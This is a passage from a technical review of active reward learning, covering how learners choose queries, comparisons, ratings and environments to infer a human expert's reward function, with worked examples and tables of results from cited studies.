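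Later work also shows how to handle the noise. *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026) estimates mutual information from 500 simulations per design and gives the Gaussian process the resulting noise variance, as in step 3. Shen and Huan (2026), in *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, reuse the same random samples for every design, so that designs share much of their error and it cancels when they are compared. In a two-dimensional test without this reuse, Bayesian optimisation found the promising region but struggled to locate the best point in it. An active learner could likewise use one set of reward samples and random numbers for all queries.

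Shen and Huan also applied their method to placing sensors to locate a pollution source. One run of the physical simulator took 1.2 seconds, so scoring a single sensor position with 10,000 samples would have taken about 3.3 hours. They replaced the simulator with a neural network that was about 100,000 times faster. When simulation is this slow, speeding it up can save far more time than using a more efficient search.

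### When enumeration or gradients work better

Enumeration is better when there are few queries and each takes little compute to score. If the expert answers with a single action, the learner can calculate the gain directly from the action probabilities under each reward sample, without simulating any answers. With 64 squares, five actions and 250 reward samples, this involves 80,000 probabilities, which a computer can process in a fraction of a second.

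Gradient methods are better suited than Bayesian optimisation to queries with many continuous parameters. Rainforth and colleagues criticise Bayesian optimisation for needing many separate estimates of information gain and for scaling poorly to such problems. *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues, 2019) avoids the separate estimates by constructing a lower bound on the information gain and using gradient ascent to adjust the design and the bound together. Foster and colleagues report that this consistently outperformed methods that estimate the information gain before searching for a design, particularly in high dimensions. Kleinegesse and Gutmann later moved from Bayesian optimisation to a method that trains a neural network to maximise a similar lower bound, described in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit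 Models by Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (2020).

Gradient-based optimisation requires the design to vary continuously, so it cannot be used to choose between grid squares. In a continuous task, the learner would have to calculate how the expert's action probabilities change with the starting state. For whole trajectories, it would also need to know how the dynamics change with the state, which a simulator may not provide.

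Bayesian optimisation suits problems with a few continuous parameters, slow evaluations and no usable gradients. Choosing the environment's dynamics as well as the starting state could be one such problem. Bajgar and colleagues' formulation allows this, but they did not test it. Scoring a new starting state can reuse the action values that the sampler has already computed. New dynamics change those values, so scoring one environment with 250 reward samples requires solving 250 more planning problems.

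Any search for a query during the round also keeps the expert waiting. Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026), in *TestBED*, report that experimental designers now usually train a neural network beforehand to choose each design from the results so far. Almost all the computation then happens before the first question, and the network can learn to plan several questions ahead. In their comparison of current methods, none was best on every task, and a well-tuned design fixed in advance did surprisingly well on several popular tasks.

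### Three uses of Bayesian optimisation in reward learning

Whether Bayesian optimisation saves the expert's time depends on who has to provide each evaluation.

| Search over | Unknown function | Cost of one evaluation | Saves the expert's time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward parameters, as in BO-IRL | How well each reward fits the demonstrations | Computer time to find the optimal policy for one reward | No, the demonstrations are fixed |
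| Candidate queries | Expected information gain of each query | Computer time to simulate many answers | Only indirectly, if better scores lead to better queries |
| Behaviours that a person rates | The person's rating of each behaviour | One rating from the person | Yes, it needs fewer ratings |

Balakrishnan and colleagues' method, BO-IRL, belongs in the first row, and the searches described above belong in the second. The third row resembles the materials design that Frazier and Wang describe, where each evaluation is a physical experiment and the aim is to find a good material in as few experiments as possible.

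### Finding the maximum or gaining knowledge

Bayesian optimisation and experimental design can choose different evaluations even when they use the same Gaussian process. Suppose the strongest alloy so far has a strength of 50. The model predicts 49 ± 1 for alloy 1 and 40 ± 3 for alloy 2, and a measurement has a standard error of 1. Expected improvement is about 0.08 for alloy 1 and 0.0003 for alloy 2, so an optimiser tests alloy 1. The information gained about an alloy's strength is ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²), where s is the standard deviation of the prediction and σ is the standard error of the measurement. This gives 0.5 bits for alloy 1 and 1.66 bits for alloy 2, so someone who wants to learn the alloys' strengths tests alloy 2, even though it is almost certainly weaker.

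Learning a function and finding its maximum are related aims, since some knowledge of the function helps in finding the maximum. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) uses the largest possible information gain to bound an optimiser's loss during the search. But finding the maximum doesn't require learning the whole function, because an optimiser can ignore regions already shown to be poor.

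A learner that uses Reward-EIG combines active learning with Bayesian optimisation. It chooses questions to learn about the reward, but within each round it only needs to find the question with the highest information gain. In the road example, the estimated gain at position 8 still has a standard deviation of 0.06 bits when the search stops. This uncertainty doesn't matter, because the learner will discard all its estimates of the gain after the expert's next answer.

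After a few ratings, an optimiser may find a walking style that a person likes but learn little about why they like it or how they would rate other styles. This is enough if the robot only needs that one style, but a robot that later has to walk on ice would need more information about the person's preferences.

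## Asking for comparisons, ratings and corrections instead of demonstrations

Most of the queries discussed so far ask the expert to act, which is not always practical. Few people can steer a robot arm with seven joints, and *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) points out that throwing a basketball is hard to demonstrate through a robot. A demonstration can also differ from what the person wants the robot to do. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves.

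Judging behaviour is usually easier than producing it, but a judgement tends to carry less information than a demonstration. An answer with K possible values can reveal at most log₂ K bits.

| Answer | Possible values | Most it can reveal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two trajectories | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with "about equal" allowed | 3 | 1.58 |
| The best of five trajectories | 5 | 2.32 |
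| A ranking of five trajectories | 120 | 6.91 |

The person's precision, rather than the scale, limits how much a rating can convey. Daniel and colleagues cite a 1956 review of experiments in which people could convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varied in one dimension, enough to distinguish 3 to 15 levels.

Most answers provide less than the maximum information. In the mud example, asking the expert which of the two routes from B is better yields 0.397 bits, the same as asking the expert to take one of them, if β is the same for judging and acting.

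Comparisons can, however, distinguish some rewards that demonstrations cannot. In the ditch example, these include a penalty of 10 for the ditch alone and a penalty of 5 for either outcome. The learner can show the expert one trajectory that ends in the ditch and another that ends on firm ground. With β = 0.2, the expert prefers firm ground 88% of the time under the first reward and 50% under the second. This works only if the expert judges the outcome rather than the decision that led to it.

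### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed a method that constructs its own pairs of trajectories to compare. The reward is a weighted sum of features, R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ), where ξ is a trajectory. For a car, the features might include its speed, its position in the lane and its distance from other cars. The learner has to find the weights w. It assumes that the expert prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with probability

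P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ(A) − φ(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β = 1 and whole trajectories in place of actions.

The learner's beliefs about w start with a total probability of 1. After an answer, the learner multiplies the probability of each w by the chance of that answer under w. Before rescaling, the total therefore falls to the average chance of the answer, and this decrease is the volume removed. If p is the average probability that the expert prefers A to B, the expert choosing A removes 1 − p and choosing B removes p. Under the rule, the learner asks about the pair with the largest guaranteed removal, min{1 − p, p}.

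In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues' method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries or did not construct new ones. They also proved a bound on the number of queries needed.

The volume removal score is highest when p = ½. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that showing the same trajectory twice always gives p = ½, and so the maximum score, although the answer reveals nothing. The paper argues that volume removal works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck at a different, more informative pair.

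Volume removal has the same fault as action entropy, which also depends only on the average prediction. For the choices in the mud example, it gives a score of 0.45 to B and 0.5 to C, where both routes are equally good.

### Several questions at once

Constructing a good pair takes a lot of computation, so Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, generate several questions at a time. To avoid filling a batch with near-identical questions, their best method starts with high-scoring pairs, then repeatedly finds the two most similar and drops the one with the lower score until the batch is the right size.

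*Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, a 2018 post from Stanford's ILIAD laboratory, gives computing times for five simulated tasks. Choosing questions one at a time took between 79 and 189 seconds per question, while choosing them in batches of ten took about 4 to 6 seconds per question. In a batch, however, the learner cannot use the first answer to choose the second question, so it may need more answers.

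In a user study in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 such questions about a driving task and 150 about a robot that tosses objects into baskets. Based on the times given in the post, each person would have waited 3.3 hours for the driving questions if they were chosen one by one, compared with about 14 minutes in batches.

### Questions that people can answer

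Bıyık, Palan and colleagues replace volume removal with expected information gain, which is the learner's uncertainty about the expert's answer minus the expert's own uncertainty. A pair of identical trajectories then scores 0, the lowest possible value.

Their example is a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be right. A robot using volume removal may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the range in half but is almost impossible to answer. Asking about 2.5 and 7.5 splits it at the same point. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the preferred speed. Someone who prefers 3 would then choose the slower option 55% of the time in the first comparison and 98% of the time in the second. Both pairs get the maximum volume removal score, but the expected information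 gain is 0.007 bits for the first and 0.74 bits for the second.

In simulations with 100 random rewards in each of four environments, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. It also led to fewer wrong answers, especially to early questions, though only slightly fewer than choosing questions at random.

The user study had 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real Fetch robot, a mobile robot with one arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them, and rated how easy each question was on a seven-point scale. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart,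 and preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05). The study did not include randomly chosen questions, so it does not show how much active choice helps.

Allowing people to answer "about equal" improved both rules in the simulations. Under the model used there, people give this answer 46% of the time when two trajectories have the same reward and about 4% of the time when the rewards differ by 4, so the answer itself is informative. Allowing it also removes the worst flaw in volume removal, since identical trajectories no longer get the maximum score.

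"Easy" here means only that the two rewards differ enough for the expert to choose confidently. A comparison can also be hard because the trajectories differ in many ways at once, so Bıyık, Palan and colleagues tried adding a penalty to favour pairs that differ mainly in one feature.

### When to stop asking

They also use the cost of each question, measured in bits, to decide when to stop. Their rule is to stop as soon as no question has an expected information gain greater than its cost. They prove that this is optimal, but only compared with asking a fixed number of further questions. A learner that decides after each answer whether to continue can sometimes do better.

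In the mud example, another question at B after two crossings is expected to gain 0.085 bits. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1 bits, the learner stops under the rule. Asking anyway loses 0.015 bits on average, but there is a 13% chance that the expert takes the detour. The learner is then much less sure about the mud, and the next question is expected to gain 0.34 bits, or 0.24 after the penalty. Asking once more, and continuing only after a detour, is therefore worth 0.13 × 0.24 − 0.015, or about 0.017 bits. The rule is a reasonable approximation, but the learner can stop too early when a surprising answer would make further questions worthwhile.

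### Rating the robot's attempts

Daniel and colleagues ask for ratings rather than comparisons, because a rating can also show how much better one attempt is than another. They fit a Gaussian process that predicts the rating from a few features of the outcome, such as the forces on a robot's fingertips during a grasp. The robot practises with the predicted ratings as its reward and asks a person for a rating only occasionally.

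This is close to the use of Bayesian optimisation in which a person provides each evaluation, but the robot cannot request an arbitrary outcome, because it does not know which movements would produce it. The acquisition function therefore chooses among outcomes that have already occurred. After each round of practice, the computer proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the outcome with the highest acquisition score.
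2. If the person has already rated that outcome, it asks nothing more in this round.
3. It also stops if the standard deviation of the predicted reward is no more than λ times the noise in the person's ratings.
4. Otherwise the robot repeats the attempt, the person rates it, and the computer updates the Gaussian process and returns to step 1.

The previous section's formula for the information gained about an alloy also applies to ratings, so the threshold λ is equivalent to a minimum information gain. With λ = 1.5, the robot asks for a rating only if it would reveal at least 0.85 bits. With λ = 3, the minimum is 1.66 bits.

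In a simulated reaching task, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings with only a moderate loss of performance. The upper confidence bound used many ratings. Probability of improvement, which scores an outcome by its chance of beating the best one so far, used the fewest but ended with slightly lower performance.

Daniel and colleagues used probability of improvement with λ = 3 to teach a real five-fingered robot hand to grasp a box. Each trial consisted of 150 attempts, of which the person rated 6 in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third. The third trial needed more ratings because a thumb joint failed, and the robot's search for a new grip produced unfamiliar outcomes. The robot learned a good grasp in all three trials. It then learned to grasp a pestle using only the ratings from the first trial. With a simple hand-written reward based on the same forces,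 it learned to pick up the box but not to keep it upright.

They also compared ratings with demonstrations on simulated movements that had to pass through one or two specified points. The figures are the reward of the best policy found.

| Ratings or demonstrations | One point: ratings | One point: demonstrations | Two points: ratings | Two points: demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 995.2 | 983.0 | 970.7 | 994.1 |
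| 10 | 999.2 | 977.3 | 998.0 | 996.0 |
| 20 | 999.2 | 984.0 | 999.1 | 996.0 |

On the harder task, five demonstrations were more useful than five ratings, but ten ratings were about as useful as ten demonstrations. The demonstrations were deliberately imperfect, which may explain why adding more of them hardly helped. The comparison counts each rating and each demonstration as one interaction, which favours demonstrations if a rating takes less of the person's time. But the robot has to make hundreds of attempts to learn from ratings.

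So few ratings are enough only when there are few features. When Daniel and colleagues instead used Bayesian optimisation to search the robot's control settings directly, they found no good solution within 50 ratings. Their later paper, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), adds an acquisition function called expected policy divergence, which they tested on a real robot swinging up a pendulum.

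### A Gaussian process learned from comparisons

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues combine a Gaussian process with comparisons, so that the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of features. Comparisons leave an added constant undetermined, so they fix the reward at zero for one arbitrary point. The probability that the expert prefers A to B is

Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as in expected improvement, and σ describes the noise in the expert's judgement. With this kind of answer, the posterior is no longer a Gaussian process. The computer approximates it by one centred on the most probable reward function, and then chooses the pair with the highest expected information gain.

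Ten people tested the method by teaching a Fetch robot a form of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person secretly gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and it had no information about where the targets were. Each method learned from 15 comparisons per person. Five more comparisons, chosen at random, tested the predictions, and each person used a nine-point scale to rate the shot that each method ranked highest.

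| Reward model and questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The first method did significantly better than the other two on both measures. However, only ten people answered five test questions each, so 0.74 and 0.62 correspond to 37 and 31 correct predictions out of 50. The ratings also suggest that the reward model mattered at least as much as the choice of questions. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme shot, so no answers could make it score a target in the middle highest. The Gaussian process did better than the weighted sum on the ratings, even with random questions.

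Fifteen comparisons are not always enough to determine how a person ranks all eight targets. There are 40,320 possible rankings, so finding the right one takes up to 15.3 bits of information, and 15 comparisons provide at most 15. Identifying the favourite target takes only 3 bits, which may be why the robot could make a good shot while still getting a quarter of its predictions wrong.

### Choosing between candidate reward functions

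Mindermann and colleagues proposed active inverse reward design in 2018. Each query is a set of candidate reward functions, from which the expert picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in a training environment. The method assumes that the chosen candidate probably leads to better behaviour than the others, judged by the true reward, but the candidate itself may be incorrect.

To predict the answer, the computer plans a trajectory for each candidate and adds up the features along it. The true reward then determines how good each trajectory is. The query therefore amounts to a comparison of trajectories, but the computer has to solve a planning problem for every option. The expert's answer gives no information if the candidates lead to the same trajectory, as at B in the mud example, where penalties of 5 and 15 both lead to a crossing.

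In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) tested this method on 12-by-12 grids with five candidates per query. With a single training environment, the learner came close to the best performance after about 50 queries but never found the true reward exactly, because one environment did not reveal the effect of every feature. In Liampas's version, the expert answers each query separately for each environment in a batch of different environments.

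| Environments per batch | Most queries per batch | Queries until the learner found the true reward | Answers from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

In the last row, the expert had to answer the single query ten times, so one answer was not enough. Liampas also tried asking for one answer for the whole batch, but the learner never converged on a reward. A candidate can be best in one environment and worst in another, so a single overall choice is hard to interpret. The drop from 50 answers to between 10 and 30 comes from the variety of environments, not from easier questions.

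A program that knew the true reward answered the queries in these experiments. A person would find it hard to judge a reward function from its numbers, and Liampas suggests showing the trajectories that the candidate reward functions produce. To the expert, the query would then be an ordinary comparison of trajectories.

Liampas's learner also acts cautiously while it is still uncertain about the reward. In one version, the planner subtracts the variance of each state's reward from the average, and in another it assumes the lowest of several sampled rewards. Subtracting the variance with a weight of one worked best. Much larger weights could make the robot stay near its starting point, where the reward was certain, and achieve nothing.

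### Critiques and corrections

Critiques like those in Cui and Niekum's method can reveal more than comparisons, because the person judges each stretch of a trajectory separately. If a 20-step trajectory changes at most once between good and bad, there are 40 possible answers, so one answer can carry up to 5.3 bits.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) combines comparisons with questions about individual features and treats both kinds of answer as noisy evidence about the same reward. In simulations, this method learned the reward faster than comparisons alone.

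*A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023), a short survey, describes a correction as replacing a trajectory in the learner's data with a better one. Like a comparison, a correction shows that one trajectory is better than another, but it also shows which improvement the person chose to make. Daniel and colleagues describe a method by Jain and others that accepts either a ranking or an improved trajectory, which need not be the best possible. A correction is therefore less demanding than a full demonstration, but the person still needs some way to change the robot's movement.

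### Comparing the outputs of language models

Comparisons and corrections are also common ways to train language models. As Ijju points out, a person either chooses between several outputs or edits one, and a sentence can serve as a trajectory. The learner usually selects from a fixed collection of outputs, so its progress depends heavily on what the collection contains.

The choice of test set can hide the benefit of choosing comparisons actively. In their robot simulations, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues found that most randomly generated trajectories were uninteresting, such as a car edging back and forth. They warn that when the test set is full of such trajectories, random comparisons can appear to work as well as actively chosen ones, or even better. They therefore selected test trajectories that differed from one another.

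The same problem could arise with language models. Suppose 90% of the available pairs concern ordinary requests and 10% concern a rare kind of request. A reward model that is always right about ordinary requests but guesses on rare ones scores 95% on a test drawn from the same collection, and 75% on a test with equal numbers of both. Actively chosen questions about the rare requests could raise the first score by at most 5 percentage points and the second by 25. If users mostly make ordinary requests, the smaller gain is the relevant one and random questions may be good enough. If mistakes on rare requests are especially harmful, the first test shows little of the benefit of choosing questions well.

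## Choosing the environment in which the expert acts

Liampas's learner needed fewer answers when its queries covered several environments, because a single environment did not reveal the effect of every feature. Demonstrations in a single environment have the same limit, so some active methods choose the environment's dynamics. They move a wall, change an object's friction or alter the road conditions in a driving simulator, and the expert then repeats the task.

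### What one environment cannot show

In the ditch example, half the steps into the mud end in the ditch and half on firm ground, so behaviour depends only on the average penalty, (d + f)/2, where d is the penalty for the ditch and f is the penalty for firm ground. Even if unlimited demonstrations determined this average exactly, say as 5, every pair of penalties with d + f = 10 would still fit.

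Demonstrations in the field where nine steps in ten end in the ditch add a second equation, which gives the value of the average penalty, 0.9d + 0.1f. If this average is 9, the only solution is d = 10 and f = 0. If it is 5, both penalties are 5.

The probability p of a ditch in the second field has to differ enough from the first field's 0.5. The two averages differ by (p − 0.5)(d − f), so the learner divides their difference by p − 0.5 to find d − f. This multiplies any error in the difference by 2.5 if p = 0.9, and by 100 if p = 0.51.

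Skalse and Abate prove that a learned reward may fail under different transition probabilities, and that it may also fail under a different discount rate if shaping the reward does not change the behaviour that the model of the expert predicts.

Cao and colleagues' result that two sufficiently different environments are enough assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy in both. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) extends this result to learning from demonstrations. The changes to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged in an environment form a subspace, and principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines, measure how far apart two such subspaces are. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward does not affect behaviour in either environment.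 A reward learned from both environments transfers to any dynamics if the second angle is large enough, and a reward learned in one environment transfers to the other if the largest angle is small.

### Letting the learner set the tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who brings the same preferences, such as courtesy towards other drivers, to many tasks. Each task adds its own known reward, such as one for parking the car. They prove that two preference functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

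A learner that can design the tasks needs very few of them. In one construction, the person can either stay in a state forever or move to a reference state with reward 0. The person has an unknown preference θ(s) for each state s, and the learner adds a task reward R(s) for staying there. The person stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative, so each demonstration can halve the range of possible preferences in every state at once. If preferences lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

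Such a demonstration is a lot to ask of a person, because it must show what they would do from every state. With 100 states, it contains 99 separate decisions. The person must also make no mistakes, since one wrong decision sends the search into the wrong half of the range.

Amin and colleagues also allow the tasks to arrive in any order, even the least helpful one. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the preferences still possible and acts on the preferences at its centre. If the resulting policy loses more than ε, the person demonstrates a better one, which rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown numbers, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. It learns little from a long run of similar tasks, but it also makes few mistakes on them.

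### Environments where the apprentice would do badly

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose from a set of available environments and model an expert who can make mistakes. Their rule picks the environment T with the highest value of

min over π of E[ V*(R, T) − V^π(R, T) ],

where the average runs over the posterior. This is the expected regret of the best apprentice policy the learner could deploy in T on its present knowledge.

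In the mud example, with penalties of 8.8 and 26.7 equally likely, suppose the learner can add obstacles that lengthen the detour.

| Path squares on the detour | Crossing is better if the penalty is below | Apprentice's route | Expected regret | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9 | detour | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 19.8 | crossing | 3.4 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 27.8 | crossing | 0 | 0.21 |

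The rule picks the detour with three squares, as information gain would. The two scores disagree about the longest detour. With the longest detour, crossing is best under either penalty, so the regret is zero, but an expert facing heavy mud would still take the detour almost half the time, and the learner could use this to estimate the penalty.

Kleine Buening and colleagues see an advantage in scoring environments by regret because it avoids those in which nobody can succeed and ignores rewards that no good policy would encounter. If the highest score falls to zero, the policy optimal for the average reward is optimal in every available environment.

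One test of the rule used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner could move obstacles. After two trajectories in each of three mazes, the learner had located all three goals. Repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random mazes also failed to reveal all three, partly because some had no route to any goal.

For larger tasks, a collection of reward estimates, one from each environment chosen so far, replaces the posterior. The tests used a continuous maze and three simulated robots with altered bodies and gravity. Every method learned from 50 trajectories. The results below are for environments the learner had not seen, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

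| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 22 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | −6 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 130 ± 1 |

Learning from several environments helped in three of the four tasks, even when the learner picked them at random. Choosing them deliberately helped further only in the maze and perhaps with the swimmer. The swimmer's movements transferred so well that simply copying them beat every reward-learning method.

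### Curvature as information

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, gives a bound on the number of demonstrations for an information-based rule for choosing environments. Kleine Buening and colleagues give no such bound. The learner has a finite set of environments that share their states, actions and reward but differ in their dynamics. In each round it picks one and observes m expert trajectories of H steps. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ. The expert maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness, so its choices are Boltzmann-like, with a known number η in the role of β.

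Let V_P(θ) be the highest value, including the bonus, that any policy can reach in environment P if the weights are θ. Its slope gives the average features that the best policy collects. Its curvature therefore measures how much the best behaviour changes when the weights change. The learner estimates the weights by minimising the sum, over all rounds, of

V_P(θ) − θ·φ̂,

where φ̂ is the average of the features in that round's trajectories. This loss is lowest where the best policy collects the same features as the expert did. High curvature gives it a sharp minimum, so a few demonstrations are enough to locate the weights. In a direction with zero curvature, behaviour does not depend on the weights, so no number of demonstrations helps.

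For a single decision about whether to step into the mud, the curvature is the matrix

M_P = ηq(1 − q)xxᵀ, with x = (p, 1 − p),

where q is the probability that the expert steps in and p the probability of the ditch. It is zero at right angles to x. With p = 0.5, for example, raising one penalty by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes nothing. The directions with positive curvature make up the identifiable subspace of the environment. This subspace doesn't depend on the true weights, so the learner can calculate it before the first demonstration.

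An expert who steps into the half-and-half field ten times may, by chance, land in the ditch seven times. Minimising the loss as written would then push the estimate ever further along the flat direction, as if the expert liked ditches. Villin and colleagues avoid this by using only the part of the weights and features that lies in the environment's identifiable subspace.

### The confidence ellipsoid and the selection rule

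Adding up the curvature matrices of the first k rounds gives the accumulated information, M_k. With high probability, the true weights θ lie close enough to the estimate θ_k that

(θ_k − θ)ᵀ M_k (θ_k − θ) ≤ b²,

where b² shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. This inequality describes an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is long in directions where the learner has little information. The score of an environment P is the largest ratio, over all identifiable directions v, of the information that P offers to the information already collected:

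g(P) = max (vᵀM_P v) / (vᵀM_k v).

The learner picks the environment with the highest score. Villin and colleagues prove that the apprentice's regret in P is at most g(P) times b², so this environment has the highest bound on regret.

Suppose three muddy fields have ditch probabilities of 50%, 60% and 90%, and for simplicity let ηq(1 − q) equal 1 in all of them. After one round in each field, M_k has rows (1.42, 0.58) and (0.58, 0.42). The ellipse is 3.3 times as long as it is wide. Along its length, the ditch penalty rises by 1 for every 2.2 that the firm-ground penalty falls. The score of a field is now xᵀM_k⁻¹x.

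| Rounds so far in the 50%, 60% and 90% fields | Score, 50% | Score, 60% | Score, 90% | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 90% |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 50% |
| 2, 1, 2 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 90% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 50% |

The rule alternates between the two extreme fields and does not return to the 60% field, whose score falls anyway because the other two provide the same information. After nine rounds the highest score is 0.25. Visiting the fields in turn takes twelve rounds to bring the highest score that low, and the difference would be larger with more fields like the 60% one.

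### Warm-up and guarantee

The rule depends on the curvature at the true weights, but the learner has only an estimate of those weights. This matters because the factor q(1 − q) is small when the expert is almost certain to avoid the mud. Such an expert provides little information, and the learner cannot estimate how certain the expert is without a rough estimate of the penalties. The method therefore begins with a round-robin warm-up over all the environments, which continues until the information in the weakest identifiable direction passes a threshold. The curvature at the estimate is then within a factor of e of the curvature at the true weights.

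This threshold is extremely conservative. With the experiments' settings (H = 100, η = 20, one trajectory per round) and a 5% chance of failure, reaching it takes more than seven million rounds, even if only one direction is identifiable. The experiments had 100 rounds, so Villin and colleagues set the warm-up to a third of them.

After the warm-up, each choice with score g multiplies the determinant of M_k by at least 1 + g. Information per round has an upper limit, so the determinant cannot grow faster than about k to the power d_U, where d_U is the number of identifiable dimensions. The scores must therefore fall roughly as d_U/k. If the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and m is not too large, the highest regret in any available environment is, after n rounds and up to logarithmic factors, of order

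d⋆d_U/(nm),

where d⋆ compares the noise in the expert's features with the information they carry. The regret falls as 1/n even though the error in the weights falls only as 1/√n, because a policy that is slightly wrong loses value in proportion to the square of the error.

The number of available environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. If only one environment is informative, the corresponding bound for round-robin has the number of environments in place of d_U.

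For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term that does not shrink with n. It depends on how strongly behaviour there responds to weights that none of the available environments can identify. A learner that has only half-and-half fields would keep this error in a 90% field however often the expert acted. (A wrong value of η adds another permanent error.)

### Where choosing helped

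Villin and colleagues ran their tests with 20 random seeds and simulated experts who followed the assumed model. In the first test, each set contained ten random environments with 20 states and five actions. When the environments were equivalent, all methods did about equally well because every environment gave the same information. As the sets became more varied, methods that learned from one environment stopped improving. The table shows the highest regret, times 100, in 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations.

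| Method | Uniformly varied set | Arbitrarily varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the uniformly varied sets, every pair of environments was meant to differ by about the same amount. Active choice visited these environments about equally often, and round-robin did nearly as well. In the arbitrarily varied sets, some environments were much more alike than others. There, active choice cut regret by about a third compared with round-robin, which did hardly better than copying the expert in a single environment.

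The second test used sets of 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid with three goals. Active choice without warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the regret that round-robin reached with 100. This saves the expert's time if rearranging the maze takes little effort. The selection adds little computation because it reuses policies that the learner has already computed to estimate the reward. Environment design has to solve extra planning problems, whose number grows with both the round and the size of the set, to roughly 5,000 by round 50 with 100 mazes.

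If an expert cannot wait between demonstrations, the learner can choose the whole sequence of environments in advance by calculating the curvature at θ = 0. With the best of three scoring formulas, this method gave a regret of 12.64 in the unseen environments after training on arbitrarily varied sets, almost the same as choosing round by round. But in the mazes, it did worse than round-robin.

### Why unsolvable mazes were informative

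About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, and the rule often picked them. If the goals are out of reach and the rest of the maze is open, an expert who follows the Boltzmann formula wanders at random. This shows that no reachable square is better than any other, since the expert would otherwise drift towards better squares. Unsolvable environments can therefore be informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that they yield no information.

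The maze has 49 squares and five actions, so the reward has 245 unknown values, all but three of which are zero. In a solvable maze, the expert soon reaches a goal and waits there, so most of the 100 steps provide little information about the other squares. The longest detour in the mud example is a milder case, since it produces no regret but provides some information.

The argument depends on the model of the expert's behaviour. A person who cannot reach any goal might stop, test the walls or complain, and a learner whose model predicts random wandering would then draw false conclusions about the reward.

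### Why skipping the warm-up worked best

The guarantee does not cover the version that did best. In the arbitrarily varied sets, regret rose steadily with the share of rounds spent on warm-up. Spending a third of the rounds on warm-up raised regret by about 15%, and using round-robin throughout roughly tripled it.

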